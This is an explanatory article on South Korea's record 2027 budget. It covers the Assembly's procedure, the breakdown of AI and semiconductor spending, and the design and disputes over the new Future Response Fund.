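# The debate over South Korea's record 2027 budget and its spending on AI and chips

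## How South Korea makes its budget, and what the government proposed for 2027

President Lee Jae Myung's government proposed South Korea's budget for the 2027 calendar year in September 2026. At 820.9 trillion won (about $600 billion), it was the largest in the country's history. The National Assembly passed an amended version of about 825 trillion won on 2 December. Worldwide demand for AI chips had greatly increased South Korean chipmakers' profits and, with them, the government's tax revenue. Most of the debate was about how to use the extra revenue. Lee and the ruling Democratic Party wanted to spend part of it on AI, semiconductors and other industries they expected to drive growth, and to save much of the rest in a new Future Response Fund. The main opposition, the People Power Party, wanted to use it to pay off debt, and objected that the government would keep borrowing in a boom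 year.

### From the cabinet to the plenary vote

South Korea's fiscal year begins on 1 January. Under Article 54 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*, the government must submit its budget bill at least 90 days before the year begins, and the Assembly must decide on it at least 30 days before, which means by 2 December.

The Ministry of Planning and Budget draws up the bill and the cabinet approves it. The cabinet approved the 2027 bill on 1 September 2026, together with a fiscal plan running to 2030, and planned to send the bill to the Assembly two days later (Kim Hyun-dong, 2026, *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑*). That left the Assembly three months, but it spent little of September or October on the bill itself. The timetable in *821조 예산전쟁 개막* (Ra Chang-hyun, 2026) has a public hearing with outside experts on 30 October, the president's budget speech on 2 November, and general questions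 to ministers on 4 and 5 November, before the bill goes to the committees.

Each standing committee examines the budgets of the ministries it oversees, and the Special Committee on Budget and Accounts examines the whole bill. The National Assembly Act (2019 text) provides for the Special Committee in Article 45, the examination of the bill in Article 84, the operating plans of public funds in Article 84-2, and the public hearing in Article 84-3.

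A subcommittee of the Special Committee bargains over the details of the bill and decides what to cut and what to raise. The 2027 bill had reached it by 15 November, when Jeon Chang-hoon (2026), in *예결소위 넘어간 예산안*, doubted that the parties would finish on time. Items the subcommittee cannot agree on go to a smaller group of negotiators. According to Cho Jung-hoon (2026), in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안*, Kim Joon-hyung, floor leader of the small Rebuilding Korea Party, complained after the vote that this group keeps no stenographic record. He also complained that the last stage had been a closed-door meeting between the floor leaders of the two big parties.

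Finally, the bill goes to the full Assembly (the plenary). Under Article 49 of the Constitution, more than half of all members must attend, and more than half of those present must vote in favour. If the Assembly has not passed a budget when the year begins, the government may keep spending in line with the previous year's budget, but only to run existing public bodies, meet obligations fixed by law and continue projects the Assembly has already approved. New programmes would have to wait, and in 2027 that would have included most of what Lee was asking for.

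### What the Assembly can and cannot do

The Assembly can cut spending on its own, but under Article 57 of the Constitution it needs the government's consent to raise any item or add a new one. The government must also get the Assembly's agreement before it issues bonds (Article 58).

The gap between the Assembly's power to cut spending and its power to add it matters most when the president's opponents hold the majority. In late 2024 the Democratic Party, then in opposition to Lee's predecessor, pushed a budget through the Special Committee that was 4.1 trillion won smaller than the government's. The Korea Times (2024) reported that it removed all special activity expenses for the president's secretariat and national security office, the prosecutors, the state audit agency and the police. The party could cut this money but had no power to move it to its own programmes.

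In 2026 the same party held both the presidency and the largest bloc in the Assembly, and consent was easier to get. According to Ra Chang-hyun's *예산안 시한 D-1* (2026), on 1 December the Democratic Party was simultaneously negotiating with the People Power Party over the whole bill and with the government over increases the party wanted for childcare fees and for shopping vouchers that support small businesses.

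A rule called automatic referral limits how long committees can hold the budget bill. If they have not finished reviewing it by 30 November, Article 85-3 of the National Assembly Act treats their review as complete the next day and sends the bill to the plenary. The parties agreed on the rule after the Assembly had missed its budget deadline for twelve years in a row, according to Asia Business Daily's *After the Advancement Act, 'Only Followed Twice'*. Since the rule took effect in 2014, the Assembly has met the deadline only four times, in 2014, 2020, 2025 and 2026, based on that article and Edaily's *국회선진화법 시행 이후 네 번째* (2026). The Assembly voted 171 to 101 to abolish the rule in November 2024, as Asia Business Daily reported in *'Automatic Budget Proposal Submission Abolished' Passes National Assembly*, but it was still in force two years later.

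The bill that reaches the floor this way is the government's original, without any of the changes that committee members have been discussing. Those changes have to be reintroduced as an amendment in the plenary. A stalemate therefore hurts the opposition more than the government, because the Assembly votes on the government's text if nobody agrees to anything else. The 2027 budget took this path. On 30 November, Edaily's *사실상 물건너간 예결위 예산안 합의* (2026) reported that last-minute talks in the Special Committee had failed on three points related to the Future Response Fund, and that the government's bill would go to the plenary the next day. The floor leaders took over the talks, reached a deal, and put an amended budget to the vote on the night of 2 December.

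Automatic referral also applies to bills that the budget depends on, once the Speaker designates them. On 27 November, Speaker Cho Jeong-sik designated 49 such bills, including the one creating the Future Response Fund, according to Edaily's *조정식 국회의장, 미래대응기금 관련법 등 49건 예산부수법안 지정* (2026). This meant the opposition could not block the fund simply by leaving the bill in committee.

### What the figures count

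The state holds its money in accounts and funds. The general account takes in most taxes and pays for most of the ministries' work. A special account reserves specific revenue for a specific purpose, and the 2027 proposal included a new one for semiconductors. A fund is separate from the accounts, can hold money from one year to the next, and follows an operating plan that the Assembly reviews alongside the budget.

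Total expenditure, the government's headline measure of the budget's size, is what the accounts and funds together will spend in the year. It excludes money the government sets aside in reserve, so the 820.9 trillion won does not include the savings planned for the Future Response Fund.

The original budget is the one the Assembly passes before the year begins, and a supplementary budget changes it partway through the year. Under Article 56 of the Constitution, only the government can draft a supplementary budget, and the Assembly has to pass it. Lee's government had used two by November 2026. Officials normally compare one original budget with the next, which leaves out whatever supplementary budgets added in between.

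South Korea usually measures its deficit by the managed fiscal balance. This is revenue minus spending, excluding the surpluses of the social security funds because the state will owe that money to future pensioners and other claimants. Total revenue in the 2027 proposal is 880.8 trillion won, almost 60 trillion more than total expenditure (Jun, 2026, *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*). Yet the government forecast a managed deficit of 0.1% of gross domestic product (GDP), because the apparent surplus is in the social security funds. The managed deficit for 2026 was 3.9% of GDP.

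National debt is the gross debt of central and local government, which means that savings are not subtracted from it. A government that borrows ten trillion won and puts it in a fund has ten trillion won more national debt. People quote the debt either in won or as a share of GDP, and when GDP grows fast, the amount in won can rise while the share falls. The government forecast that the share would fall from 51.6% in 2026 to 48.3% in 2027. The People Power Party preferred to quote the amount in won, which was rising.

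### The chip boom and the proposal

AI data centres need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that can feed data to AI processors very quickly. South Korea's Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix are leading makers of it. Both companies were earning unprecedented profits by September 2026, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *South Korea proposes record $761b 2027 budget to supercharge AI investment* (2026). CNA's *South Korea's president vows to make bold AI investment* (2026) reports that demand for these chips has also lifted the country's exports. Lee said in November that the economy had grown 3.8% in the first half of the year and that annual exports were approaching $1 trillion.

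The government expected tax revenue to grow by 40.7% in 2027, to 584.4 trillion won, an increase of about 169 trillion. It expected corporate tax receipts to more than double, to 216.7 trillion, supplying well over 100 trillion of that increase. Corporate tax falls on profits, so it rose faster than the economy did. Much of the new revenue therefore depends on company profits, in an economy where one industry was doing unusually well.

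The government proposed total expenditure of 820.9 trillion won for 2027, up 93 trillion won, or 12.8%, from the original 2026 budget of 727.9 trillion. This is the largest percentage increase on record. Kim Hyun-dong puts growth in the preceding years at 5.1% in 2023, 2.8% in 2024, 2.5% in 2025 and 8.1% in 2026. Growth accelerated after President Lee took office in June 2025, following what Reuters described as three years of austerity under his predecessor. The 2027 budget was the first that Lee's government had prepared from beginning to end, as the Democratic Party's floor leader pointed out during the final talks.

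The government named five priority areas, for which Jun reported these amounts:

| Priority area | 2027 proposal (trillion won) | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three megaprojects (semiconductors, physical AI, AI data centres) and AI | 21.3 | +97.2% |
| Future growth engines, such as fusion, small nuclear reactors, quantum technology and aerospace | 62.8 | +22.7% |
| Support for young people, from education and jobs to housing and childbirth | 43.3 | +53.5% |
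| Reducing inequality, including regional investment and jobs for older people | 117.1 | not given |
| Public safety and economic security | 38.3 | not given |

Physical AI is AI that controls robots and other machines. The AI and chip programmes drew the headlines and grew fastest among the priorities with published growth rates, but their 21.3 trillion won is about 2.6% of total expenditure. The inequality programmes are more than five times as large. When the budget is divided by field of government instead, spending on industry, small business and energy grew most, by nearly 30% to 41.2 trillion won.

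The government also claimed record savings. It said it had reviewed every programme from scratch, abolished about 2,100 of them (more than a tenth of the total), and cut 38.6 trillion won from discretionary spending, which the law does not require.

### What Lee said he wanted

A president's budget speech to the Assembly explains the bill and asks for votes. Lee began his, on 2 November, with the recovery and then discussed the people it had missed. According to the text published by Nam Hae-in (2026) in *李대통령 "경제 좋아져도 내 살림 팍팍하다는 호소에 답할 때"*, he spoke of young people who cannot find a first job, struggling shopkeepers and slow regional economies. He said the government had to answer citizens who hear that the economy is better but whose household finances are as tight as before. He called this pattern "K-shaped growth", in which some people's fortunes rise while others' fall. He proposed to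 stop treating growth and redistribution as alternatives and to move from growth for a few regions and companies to growth for everyone.

The budget's two stated aims were to secure the country's place in future industries early and to "ensure that national growth leads to better lives for our people", in the English version quoted by Yi (2026) in *Lee pitches future-oriented fund as he seeks parliamentary support for record-high budget*. Lee promised the 21.3 trillion won for AI and the megaprojects, and another 13.8 trillion for ten fields of technology that might follow semiconductors as a source of growth. He also promised a record 6.7% rise in the income benchmark that determines who qualifies for about 60 benefit programmes and how much the poorest households receive. He said the Future Response Fund would serve both investment and the stability of public finances.

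Lee also named three principles behind the drafting, which Lee Ji-an (2026), in *미래대응기금 162조는 전략적 플랫폼*, lists as efficient investment, direct spending first, and preference for the regions. The summary of the speech by Lee Ha-young (2026), in *李대통령, 국회서 820조 예산안 시정연설*, shows what they meant in practice:

- For efficiency, the government had restructured 6,476 programmes worth 107.2 trillion won, a much larger figure than the discretionary savings it announced in September.
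- For direct spending, it had turned 17 tax breaks worth 1.9 trillion won, including those for marriage and childbirth, into payments. A tax break is worth little to someone who pays little tax, whereas a payment reaches them in full.
- For the regions, it had raised to 61 the number of programmes that give areas outside the capital better terms.

Lee also used the speech to reply directly to the opposition. Choi Jong-geun and Song Ji-won (2026) reported in *성장 36번·지원 24번* that he granted some merit to the People Power Party's call to repay debt with the extra revenue, then asked whether doing so would serve lasting growth. They also counted 36 uses of the word "growth" in the speech. Lee had been blunter in August, when he told the cabinet that this was no time to become "fixated on managing short-term fiscal figures", as translated in Financial News' *President Lee Jae Myung Says Budget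 Drafting Should Not Be Obsessed With* (2026). He closed the speech by asking the Assembly to pass the budget and its related laws by 2 December.

### The parties and their negotiators

Voters elected the current 300-seat Assembly in April 2024. The Democratic Party and its allied list won 175 seats, the People Power Party and its list won 108, and the Rebuilding Korea Party won 12. By-elections and departures have changed these numbers somewhat since then.

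Kim Min-seok led the Democratic Party during the budget debate, but its most important negotiator was Han Byung-do, the floor leader, who runs the party's business in the Assembly. Lee Kwang-jae chaired the budget subcommittee. Jeong Jeom-sik was the People Power Party's floor leader. Yoo Sang-bum spoke for that party on the Special Committee, and Bae Jun-young spoke for it on the standing committee for finance and planning. Park Hong-geun, the budget minister, had presented the government's proposal.

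The two parties had taken their positions long before the committees met. On 2 September, the day after the cabinet's decision, Democratic Party leaders dismissed accusations of fiscal recklessness as "distorted", according to Financial News' *Ruling Party* (2026). The day before Lee's speech, the party's chief spokesman, Park Sung-joon, called the budget a bold investment to restart stalled growth. Choi Bo-yoon, his counterpart in the People Power Party, called it a blank cheque drawn on future generations and said her party would not sign. The next morning, People Power Party lawmakers protested against the fund and the rising debt as Lee walked past them to the podium.

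At the start of December, the People Power Party was demanding that the Assembly cut the entire Future Response Fund, but it had few ways to force this. The government's bill had reached the floor without the party's agreement, and Han told his members on 1 December that he would negotiate to the end but pass the budget by the deadline even if the talks failed.

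## What counts as AI and chip spending

The 21.3 trillion won that Lee promised for AI and the three megaprojects would pay for AI processors, robot trials and a public chatbot, as well as electricity substations, water supply and new capital for two state-controlled utilities. Lee told the Assembly it was "nearly twice this year's amount", according to the Reuters translation in AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment* (2026). The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) puts its own AI budget at 9.42 trillion won. The two totals overlap, and neither is a simple measure of the South Korean government's AI spending.

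### Inside the 21.3 trillion won

The government calls this priority area "three megaprojects + AI", and more than half of the money goes to the AI part. The table combines amounts from Park Soo-hyung's *821조 슈퍼예산 편성* (2026), Xu's *2027년 예산안 820조 9000억 원* (2026), and Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026).

| Part | 2027 proposal (trillion won) | What it pays for |
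|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 3.4 | A new special account, a chip cluster in the southwest, research |
| Physical AI | 3.1 (0.9 in 2026) | Trials of robots and AI-controlled machines, training data for them |
| AI data centres | 0.5 (0.2 in 2026) | A test site for Korean-made equipment, research, help for exporters |
| Power, water and industrial sites | 2.1 | Grid and water works, capital for utilities |
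| AI models, public AI services and other AI programmes | about 12 | Processors, training data, a public chatbot and many smaller programmes |

The first four rows add up to 9.1 trillion won, or 43% of the total. Jun assigned the whole 21.3 trillion to the megaprojects, which makes them look more than twice as large as they are. The Financial News headline understates the spending, putting semiconductors at 340 billion won and infrastructure at 200 billion, about a tenth of the amounts in the Korean reports. The article itself lists a single infrastructure item of 610.8 billion, so the headline figures are almost certainly a unit conversion error from Korean.

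"Megaproject" can also refer to the three projects' total announced cost, including private investment. Lee put that cost at 1,558 trillion won when he announced the projects in June 2026, according to Theresia (2026), in *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*. This is nearly twice the entire 2027 budget. The private investment includes an 800 trillion won expansion of chip production led by Samsung and SK Hynix. The state's 21.3 trillion won for 2027 is about 1.4% of the announced cost.

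The claim that spending will nearly double is based on an increase of 97.2%, from 10.8 trillion won in 2026 to 21.3 trillion in 2027. But the Assembly passed the 2026 budget half a year before the megaprojects existed, so officials must have worked out the 10.8 trillion afterwards by sorting older programmes into the new category. In November 2025 the government put its 2026 AI budget at 10.1 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Emphasizing Korea's First Budget to Usher in the AI Era*.

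### The science ministry's 9.42 trillion won

The science ministry divides its AI budget into four blocks. Jang Yu-mi (2026), in *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액*, and Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*, give these amounts:

| Block | 2026 (trillion won) | 2027 proposal (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level AI models and technology | 2.61 | 5.59 |
| AI services and their use | 1.21 | 1.86 |
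| "Inclusive AI society" (universities, training, international cooperation) | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| The ministry's part of the three megaprojects | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Total | 5.09 | 9.42 |

The ministry reported an increase of 84.3%, although its own amounts work out to 85%. Its AI budget was 1.5 trillion won in 2025, so it would grow more than sixfold in two years.

Very little of this money is for the megaprojects. The science ministry has 0.8 trillion of the 9.1 trillion won for chips, physical AI, data centres and infrastructure, so other ministries must have more than nine-tenths of it. The science ministry's main job is AI models.

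It also says that its 9.42 trillion won is 57% of all government spending on AI, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion, almost 5 trillion less than Lee's figure. Chips and infrastructure probably account for much of the gap, since Lee's 21.3 trillion falls to 15.8 trillion without them. Rounding in the 57% is too small to explain the remaining difference of about 0.7 trillion, which may come from AI programmes that the government files elsewhere. Park Soo-hyung, for instance, lists 2.1 trillion won of AI education and training for 3.9 million people alongside the future growth engines, a separate priority area.

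### What the main items buy

Processors are the largest single item in the science ministry's AI budget, at 3.85 trillion won, or 41% of the total. The government wants 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in AI, from Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation or an equivalent. That works out to 385 million won (about $280,000) per GPU, but the true unit price should be lower because the item covers more than the purchase. *과기정통부 역대 최대 규모 2027년 예산안 발표* (Kim Ju-eun, 2026) describes the item as strengthening the use of AI computing resources, "including" the 10,000 GPUs. The ministry plans to start work on its new AI model before the new GPUs arrive, using 7,000 processors it already has and 8,000 rented ones.

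**Training data (0.8 trillion won).** The ministry wants about 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, often a word or part of one. The price works out at about 0.8 won per token. The programme's budget was 30 billion won in 2026, so it would grow about 27-fold.

Spending on processors and data, plus 25 billion won for recruiting and training top researchers, comes to 4.675 trillion won. This is the government's 4.7 trillion won programme for a frontier model, one that can compete with the best in the world. The state would take an equity stake in the project and share any profits. An older programme, the "independent AI foundation model" project, already pays Korean companies to compete at building models and drops some of them after each round. Its next evaluation is due in early 2027, and Seo reports that the ministry is considering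 linking the two programmes.

**"AI for All" (0.25 trillion won).** Everyone in South Korea would get free access to a general chatbot and to AI agents for public services, all built on Korean models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. In late August the government chose three consortia to run the service, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. Gong Jin-ho, a science ministry official, said the money would cover renting about 2,000 of Nvidia's older B200 processors, enough for 10 million users a day. That is around a fifth of the population, at a cost of 25,000 won (about $18) per daily user for the year. The service accounts for 1.2% of the 21.3 trillion won, though it gets a good deal of public attention.

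**Physical AI trials (2.6 trillion won).** Budget minister Park Hong-geun gave this figure, which is most of the 3.1 trillion won for physical AI. The trials would use robots and other AI-controlled machines in eight fields, including factories, construction, farming, defence, care and ports. Government bodies would also buy Korean AI robots in large numbers. One programme, worth 290 billion won, would record the know-how of experienced factory workers as data for AI systems. The science ministry's smaller share includes 40 billion won for a centre to train physical AI and 26 billion won for trials in postal logistics, according to Park Soo-hyung's *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.6조* (2026).

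The **semiconductor special account** reserves 2.6 trillion won for production capacity, core technology and the chip industry's suppliers. It is based on a semiconductor law under which a committee chaired by the president draws up five-year plans. In July, *반도체산업, 위기에서 슈퍼사이클로* (2026), a magazine issue from the state research institute KDI, put the planned account at about 2 trillion won. The account had grown to 2.6 trillion won by the time the cabinet approved the budget. Some of that may not be new spending, because a special account can take over programmes that the general account used to fund.

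The government also plans 1.5 trillion won for the southwestern chip cluster in 2027 and 6 trillion over four years. The special account and the cluster support add up to 4.1 trillion, more than the 3.4 trillion total for semiconductors. Either part of the cluster money comes out of the special account, or the government counts it under infrastructure.

Utilities and sites account for 2.1 trillion won of the AI and chip spending. The biggest item is 610.8 billion won to stabilise the power grid, partly with large batteries. Another 500 billion won would go to the Korea Electric Power Corporation and 250 billion won to the Korea Water Resources Corporation as new capital. These two transfers make up more than a third of the 2.1 trillion won, and the utilities would invest the money in construction later.

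### Figures that overlap

On the day of Lee's speech, the headline of Choi Ki-chang (2026), *李, 첨단산업 성장 시대 연다*, set 21.3 trillion won for chips and AI next to 39.5 trillion for research and development (R&D). Adding them to get 60.8 trillion would count AI research twice, because it belongs to both categories. Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026) counts 5.8 trillion won of the R&D budget as megaproject research. It also lists 4.1 trillion for AI among ten strategic technologies, and some of that may be money already counted.

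Even the government's five priority areas may overlap. Park Soo-hyung places the whole R&D budget inside the 62.8 trillion won for future growth engines, which the government presents as separate from the megaprojects. If Park is right, the 5.8 trillion won of megaproject research is counted in two of the areas. The Future Response Fund will provide money for some AI programmes, so its project spending cannot be added to the AI total either.

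### Is the budget built around AI?

The 21.3 trillion won is only 2.6% of total expenditure, and the 16.5 trillion implied by the science ministry's 57% figure is 2%. Defence gets 73.3 trillion, and health, welfare and employment get 289 trillion. English-language headlines in September nevertheless described the government as betting big on AI and supercharging AI investment.

AI accounts for more of the growth in the budget, but still only a small part. The table shows how much each priority area contributes to the 93 trillion won increase, calculated from Park Soo-hyung's amounts for 2026 and 2027. The shares cannot be added together because the areas may overlap.

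| Priority area | Increase (trillion won) | Share of the 93 trillion increase |
|---|---|---|
| Three megaprojects and AI | 10.5 | 11% |
| Future growth engines | 11.6 | 12% |
| Support for young people | 15.1 | 16% |
| Reducing inequality | 31.4 | 34% |
| Public safety and economic security | 7.6 | 8% |

Spending on programmes against inequality grows by three times as much as spending on AI and the megaprojects. Even when defined as broadly as possible to include the growth engines, technology spending accounts for less than a quarter of the total increase. AI matters far more to the 2027 budget's revenue, through the taxes chipmakers pay.

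### The case for public money

Lee argues that spending on technology now will pay for itself. He told the cabinet in September that the government should use its extra resources to "enlarge the economic pie" and so create more fiscal room later. The budget ministry worries that a shrinking workforce and stagnant productivity will lock in low growth. Money Today puts potential growth, the rate the economy can sustain without overheating, at around 1%.

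The supporters Jang cites say that training a frontier AI model takes so many processors that Korean companies cannot afford it by themselves. Koo Hyuk-chae, a vice science minister, said the government would give full support in processors and data to obtain a top-level Korean model. Critics said the older model-building contest spread processors across several companies in its early rounds and was too slow to catch up with the leaders. Putting 10,000 new processors behind one programme addresses that problem, but the loss would be larger if the programme failed.

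Publicly owned computing power could also help those who would never train a frontier model. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the government to reserve some of its processors for small companies and university laboratories, and to publish the sharing rules early. Kim Dong-won (2026) reported his proposals in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* the day after the budget passed. Without rules like these, the shared computing power may go mostly to the companies building the national model.

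The argument is easiest to accept for power and water. A chip plant or data centre cannot run without transmission lines and a water supply, and in South Korea state-controlled companies are mainly responsible for building them. Even private investors with hundreds of trillions of won to spend may have to wait for these companies to build a substation.

### The objections

Jang recalls that critics of the 2026 budget, which put more than 2 trillion won into processors, said the benefits went to foreign chipmakers and the few Korean companies big enough to run such projects. The 2027 budget nearly doubles spending on processors. In her September column *인공지능 예산 유감*, Kim Ji-sun (2026) argued that small companies were feeling no benefit while programmes for software, data and cloud computing shrank. She wanted more AI vouchers, which let small companies and researchers choose and pay for AI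 services themselves.

Funding the development of Korean AI products does not ensure that anyone will buy them. Ko told Kim Dong-won that the government should become the "first customer" of Korean AI companies, because many have good technology but no sales record to show other buyers. He also warned that state-built public chatbots could take business from private ones. "AI for All" partly avoids this because private consortia run it on Korean models, but a free service for 10 million people a day is still hard competition for any Korean company trying to sell its own chatbot. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI company 42Maru, proposed judging the budget by how many companies grow through AI rather than by how much the government spends.

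Kim Ji-sun compared spending on AI without proper checks to pouring water into a bottomless jar. The 2026 budget had drawn similar complaints. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026* reported criticism that programmes lacked detailed plans, that ministries were not coordinating, and that some projects had skipped the preliminary feasibility review, in which analysts test whether a large project is worth its cost. These criticisms apply in part to the 2027 budget, because it expands several of the same programmes before there has been much time to see results.

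More than nine-tenths of the megaproject money is outside the science ministry, and several ministries are paying for related work on physical AI, chips and data. The frontier model programme and the older contest have much the same purpose, which is presumably why the ministry is thinking of linking them. Some repetition is useful in research because teams may try different approaches, but it is harder to defend when ministries buy the same data or equipment twice.

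The ministries would have to spend much more in 2027 than they are used to. Physical AI spending would more than triple, and the training data programme would grow from 30 billion won to 800 billion. The number of specialised "AI-centred" universities would rise from 18 to 67 on a budget only 57% larger, so the average grant would fall from about 6.6 billion won to 2.8 billion. Handing capital to a utility is quick, but finding a trillion tokens of good data, or enough factories ready to test robots, could take longer than a year.

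National R&D spending grows by about 11%, slightly less than the budget as a whole, and Money Today reports concern that AI will crowd out basic science. Koo replied that basic research was also growing. Park Soo-hyung's figures for grants to individual researchers support this, rising from 2.27 trillion won to 2.44 trillion. However, the ministry plans to fund about 18,000 projects with that money instead of 15,300, so the average project would get roughly 8% less. Within AI, the ministry would almost double its programme for AI safety technology to 15.2 billion won, or 0.16% of its AI budget.

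The omission of a much smaller sum from the budget also caused a dispute. The Ministry of Education wanted 3 billion won for a national AI education research centre, which would study over many years how AI affects learning and what schools should teach. The budget ministry removed all of it while drafting the bill because it thought the centre would duplicate other research, according to *AI 시대 교육 '백년지대계' 연구 예산 전액 삭감* (Park Jong-jin, 2026). Supporters answered that existing institutes mostly run studies of one to three years. The president's own AI strategy committee had recommended the centre, and people in the education technology industry asked the Assembly to restore the money. The budget ministry may have been right about the overlap, but the centre would have cost less than a thousandth as much as the processor purchase.

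### What happened to the AI items in the Assembly

The science ministry's AI budget came through the review almost unchanged. Kim Dong-won reports a final total of 9.4 trillion won, the same as in September, with 0.8 trillion for the ministry's part of the megaprojects. He puts spending on processors, data and talent at 4.6 trillion, while the government had said 4.7 trillion. The difference may not be a cut, since the proposed 4.675 trillion is 4.7 when rounded and 4.6 when truncated. Totals this coarse could hide changes of tens of billions of won in either direction, but not a large net cut. Chae Hyo-geun, vice-chairman of an association of IT service companies, thought the budget had changed too little since September for the software industry to notice.

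These totals exclude the semiconductor special account and most of the physical AI trials, which are too large to be part of the science ministry's 0.8 trillion won for the megaprojects.

The Democratic Party and the government agreed on the special account and the 10,000 processors on 25 August, a week before the cabinet approved the bill (Cho Seung-jin, *당정, 내년 예산안에 '반도체 특별회계' 신설*, 2026). The People Power Party responded the same day by accusing the government of spending the chip windfall "for show" (Financial News, *Massive Investment, Including a Future Fund, in a Super Budget*, 2026). A party can object to how the government uses the extra tax revenue without opposing support for AI or chips. But the People Power Party also demanded that the entire Future Response Fund be cut, and the fund was to finance some of the AI programmes.

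## How the Future Response Fund works, and who controls it

Under the government's proposal, the Future Response Fund would receive 162.3 trillion won in 2027 and spend a little over a quarter of it on projects. Most of the rest would stay in the fund as savings. The People Power Party objected to saving this money while the national debt was growing, and to how freely ministers would be able to use it.

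### Above-trend revenue and excess revenue

The budget ministry announced its plan for the fund on 21 August 2026. The fund's main source of money is above-trend revenue, a concept the ministry introduced for this purpose. According to Money Today's *'Fiscal Reservoir' New Future Response Fund Established* (2026), it is the amount by which revenue from domestic taxes (national taxes other than customs duties) in the coming year's budget exceeds a trend value. The ministry calculates the trend from the average yearly growth of actual domestic tax receipts over the past ten years.

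Excess revenue is the tax that comes in beyond the budget's forecast. The two measures therefore compare different things:

- Above-trend revenue = forecast revenue − trend value
- Excess revenue = actual revenue − forecast revenue

Suppose a government collected 100 trillion won in domestic taxes this year, and receipts have grown by an average of 5% a year. If the trend line starts from this year's receipts, the trend value for next year is 105 trillion. A boom leads the government to forecast 130 trillion, so next year's budget contains 25 trillion of above-trend revenue. If the government collects 138 trillion, the 8 trillion above the forecast is excess revenue. If it collects only 122 trillion, it falls 8 trillion short of its forecast, even though revenue is still 17 trillion above trend.

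The government normally needs a supplementary budget to spend excess revenue, but it can plan to use above-trend revenue before the year begins. According to Lee Hee-kyung (2026), in *'초과→추가세수' 용어 변경 왜*, this was why officials stopped calling the chip windfall "excess revenue" in the summer and switched to a term that English-language articles translate as "additional revenue".

Some excess revenue would also go into the fund. On 30 September the finance ministry raised its estimate of 2026 tax revenue by 63.2 trillion won, including 56.2 trillion in domestic taxes. Kim Yong-hoon (2026) calculated in *200조 넘보는 미래기금* that the fund would grow to 218.5 trillion won if it received all of the extra domestic tax revenue.

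Lee Sang-min of the Center for Fiscal Reform, a research group, thought this would reward bad forecasting. In Financial News' *Criticism of the Future Response Fund as a "slush fund"* (2026), he compared the general account to regular troops and the fund to "private troops" that a government could build up by deliberately forecasting too little revenue. But a low forecast reduces above-trend revenue. In the example above, forecasting 120 trillion instead of 130 trillion would lower above-trend revenue from 25 trillion to 15 trillion and raise excess revenue from 8 trillion to 18 trillion, leaving the total at 33 trillion. The fund would therefore be no larger even if it received all the excess. However, more of its money would arrive after the Assembly had finished with the budget, so Lee Sang-min's concern about control is more convincing than his concern about size.

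The fund would also collect investment returns, part of the state's year-end surplus, and savings from a reform of school funding. Local education offices have received a fixed share of domestic taxes since 1972, currently 20.79%. The government wanted to link their grant to economic growth and the number of school-age children instead, so that it would no longer rise automatically with chip profits.

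Local governments would lose some automatic funding too. They receive 19.24% of domestic taxes through the local allocation tax, but the government's bills would exclude money paid into the fund from that calculation. Each 100 won of domestic tax paid into the fund would reduce the local allocation tax by about 19 won. The fund would support the regions through its own programmes.

### Where the 162.3 trillion won would go

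| Use | 2027 proposal (trillion won) | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45.4 | 28% |
| Reducing new bond issues | 12.5 | 8% |
| Fund reserve | 104.4 | 64% |

The 12.5 trillion won would replace money the government would otherwise have borrowed. The project money would go to four areas. Lim Kyung-gu's *내년 예산안 821조 '역대 최대'* (2026) gives the amounts, and Financial News' *53 Trillion Won for Youth Housing and Regional Growth* (2026) gives the examples.

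| Project area | 2027 proposal (trillion won) | Examples (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Youth | 13.3 | Public rental housing (1.4), help with finding a first job (0.4) |
| Growth engines | 14.2 | Frontier AI model (4.7), capital for the Korea Electric Power Corporation (0.5) |
| Regions | 10.3 | Regional growth grants (3.5), multipurpose local service centres (1.5) |
| Education and talent | 7.6 | Internship semesters (0.5), scholarships at regional national universities (0.2) |

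Some reports give 15.3 trillion won for the regions and 10.1 trillion for education and talent, bringing the total for the four areas to 52.9 trillion. These larger amounts include 7.5 trillion of savings held in the two areas' accounts. The other 96.9 trillion of the reserve would be in the fund's general account.

The fund would pay for the whole frontier model programme, which makes up a third of the fund's spending on growth engines. It would also spend on "AI for All", support for AI data centres and a programme to record factory workers' know-how, bringing its AI spending to at least 5.5 trillion won. This is 12% of its project spending and about 3% of the whole fund.

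### Investment platform and reservoir

Budget minister Park Hong-geun called the fund both a "strategic investment platform" for putting the extra tax revenue to productive use and a device for stabilising public finances.

Woo Seok-jin, an economist at Myongji University, defended the first purpose at the Assembly's budget hearing on 30 October. He argued that infrastructure and training take years, so a government that waits for a shortage before investing will miss its chance. He expected the fund to remove bottlenecks early and encourage private investment. Yang Jun-mo of Yonsei University told the same hearing that the fund's purpose and its methods for checking results were unclear.

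Much of the project spending was not new. Expert staff of the Assembly's finance and planning committee sorted 129 projects and found that 53, worth 18.2 trillion won, had moved into the fund unchanged from elsewhere in the budget. Yeo Dong-jun (2026), in *빚 내 만든 저수지 vs 미래 종잣돈*, reports that these made up 40.1% of the project money. Reorganised programmes made up another 17.2%, and entirely new projects the remaining 42.7%. Moving an old programme into the fund frees the same amount in the part of the budget that used to fund it, so the fund would indirectly help pay for ordinary government spending.

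The staff also questioned whether some projects belonged in the fund. The growth account included 350 billion won for electricity discounts that the Korea Electric Power Corporation had been partly paying for with its own money. The staff accepted that vulnerable customers might need the help, but doubted that the discounts counted as a growth engine.

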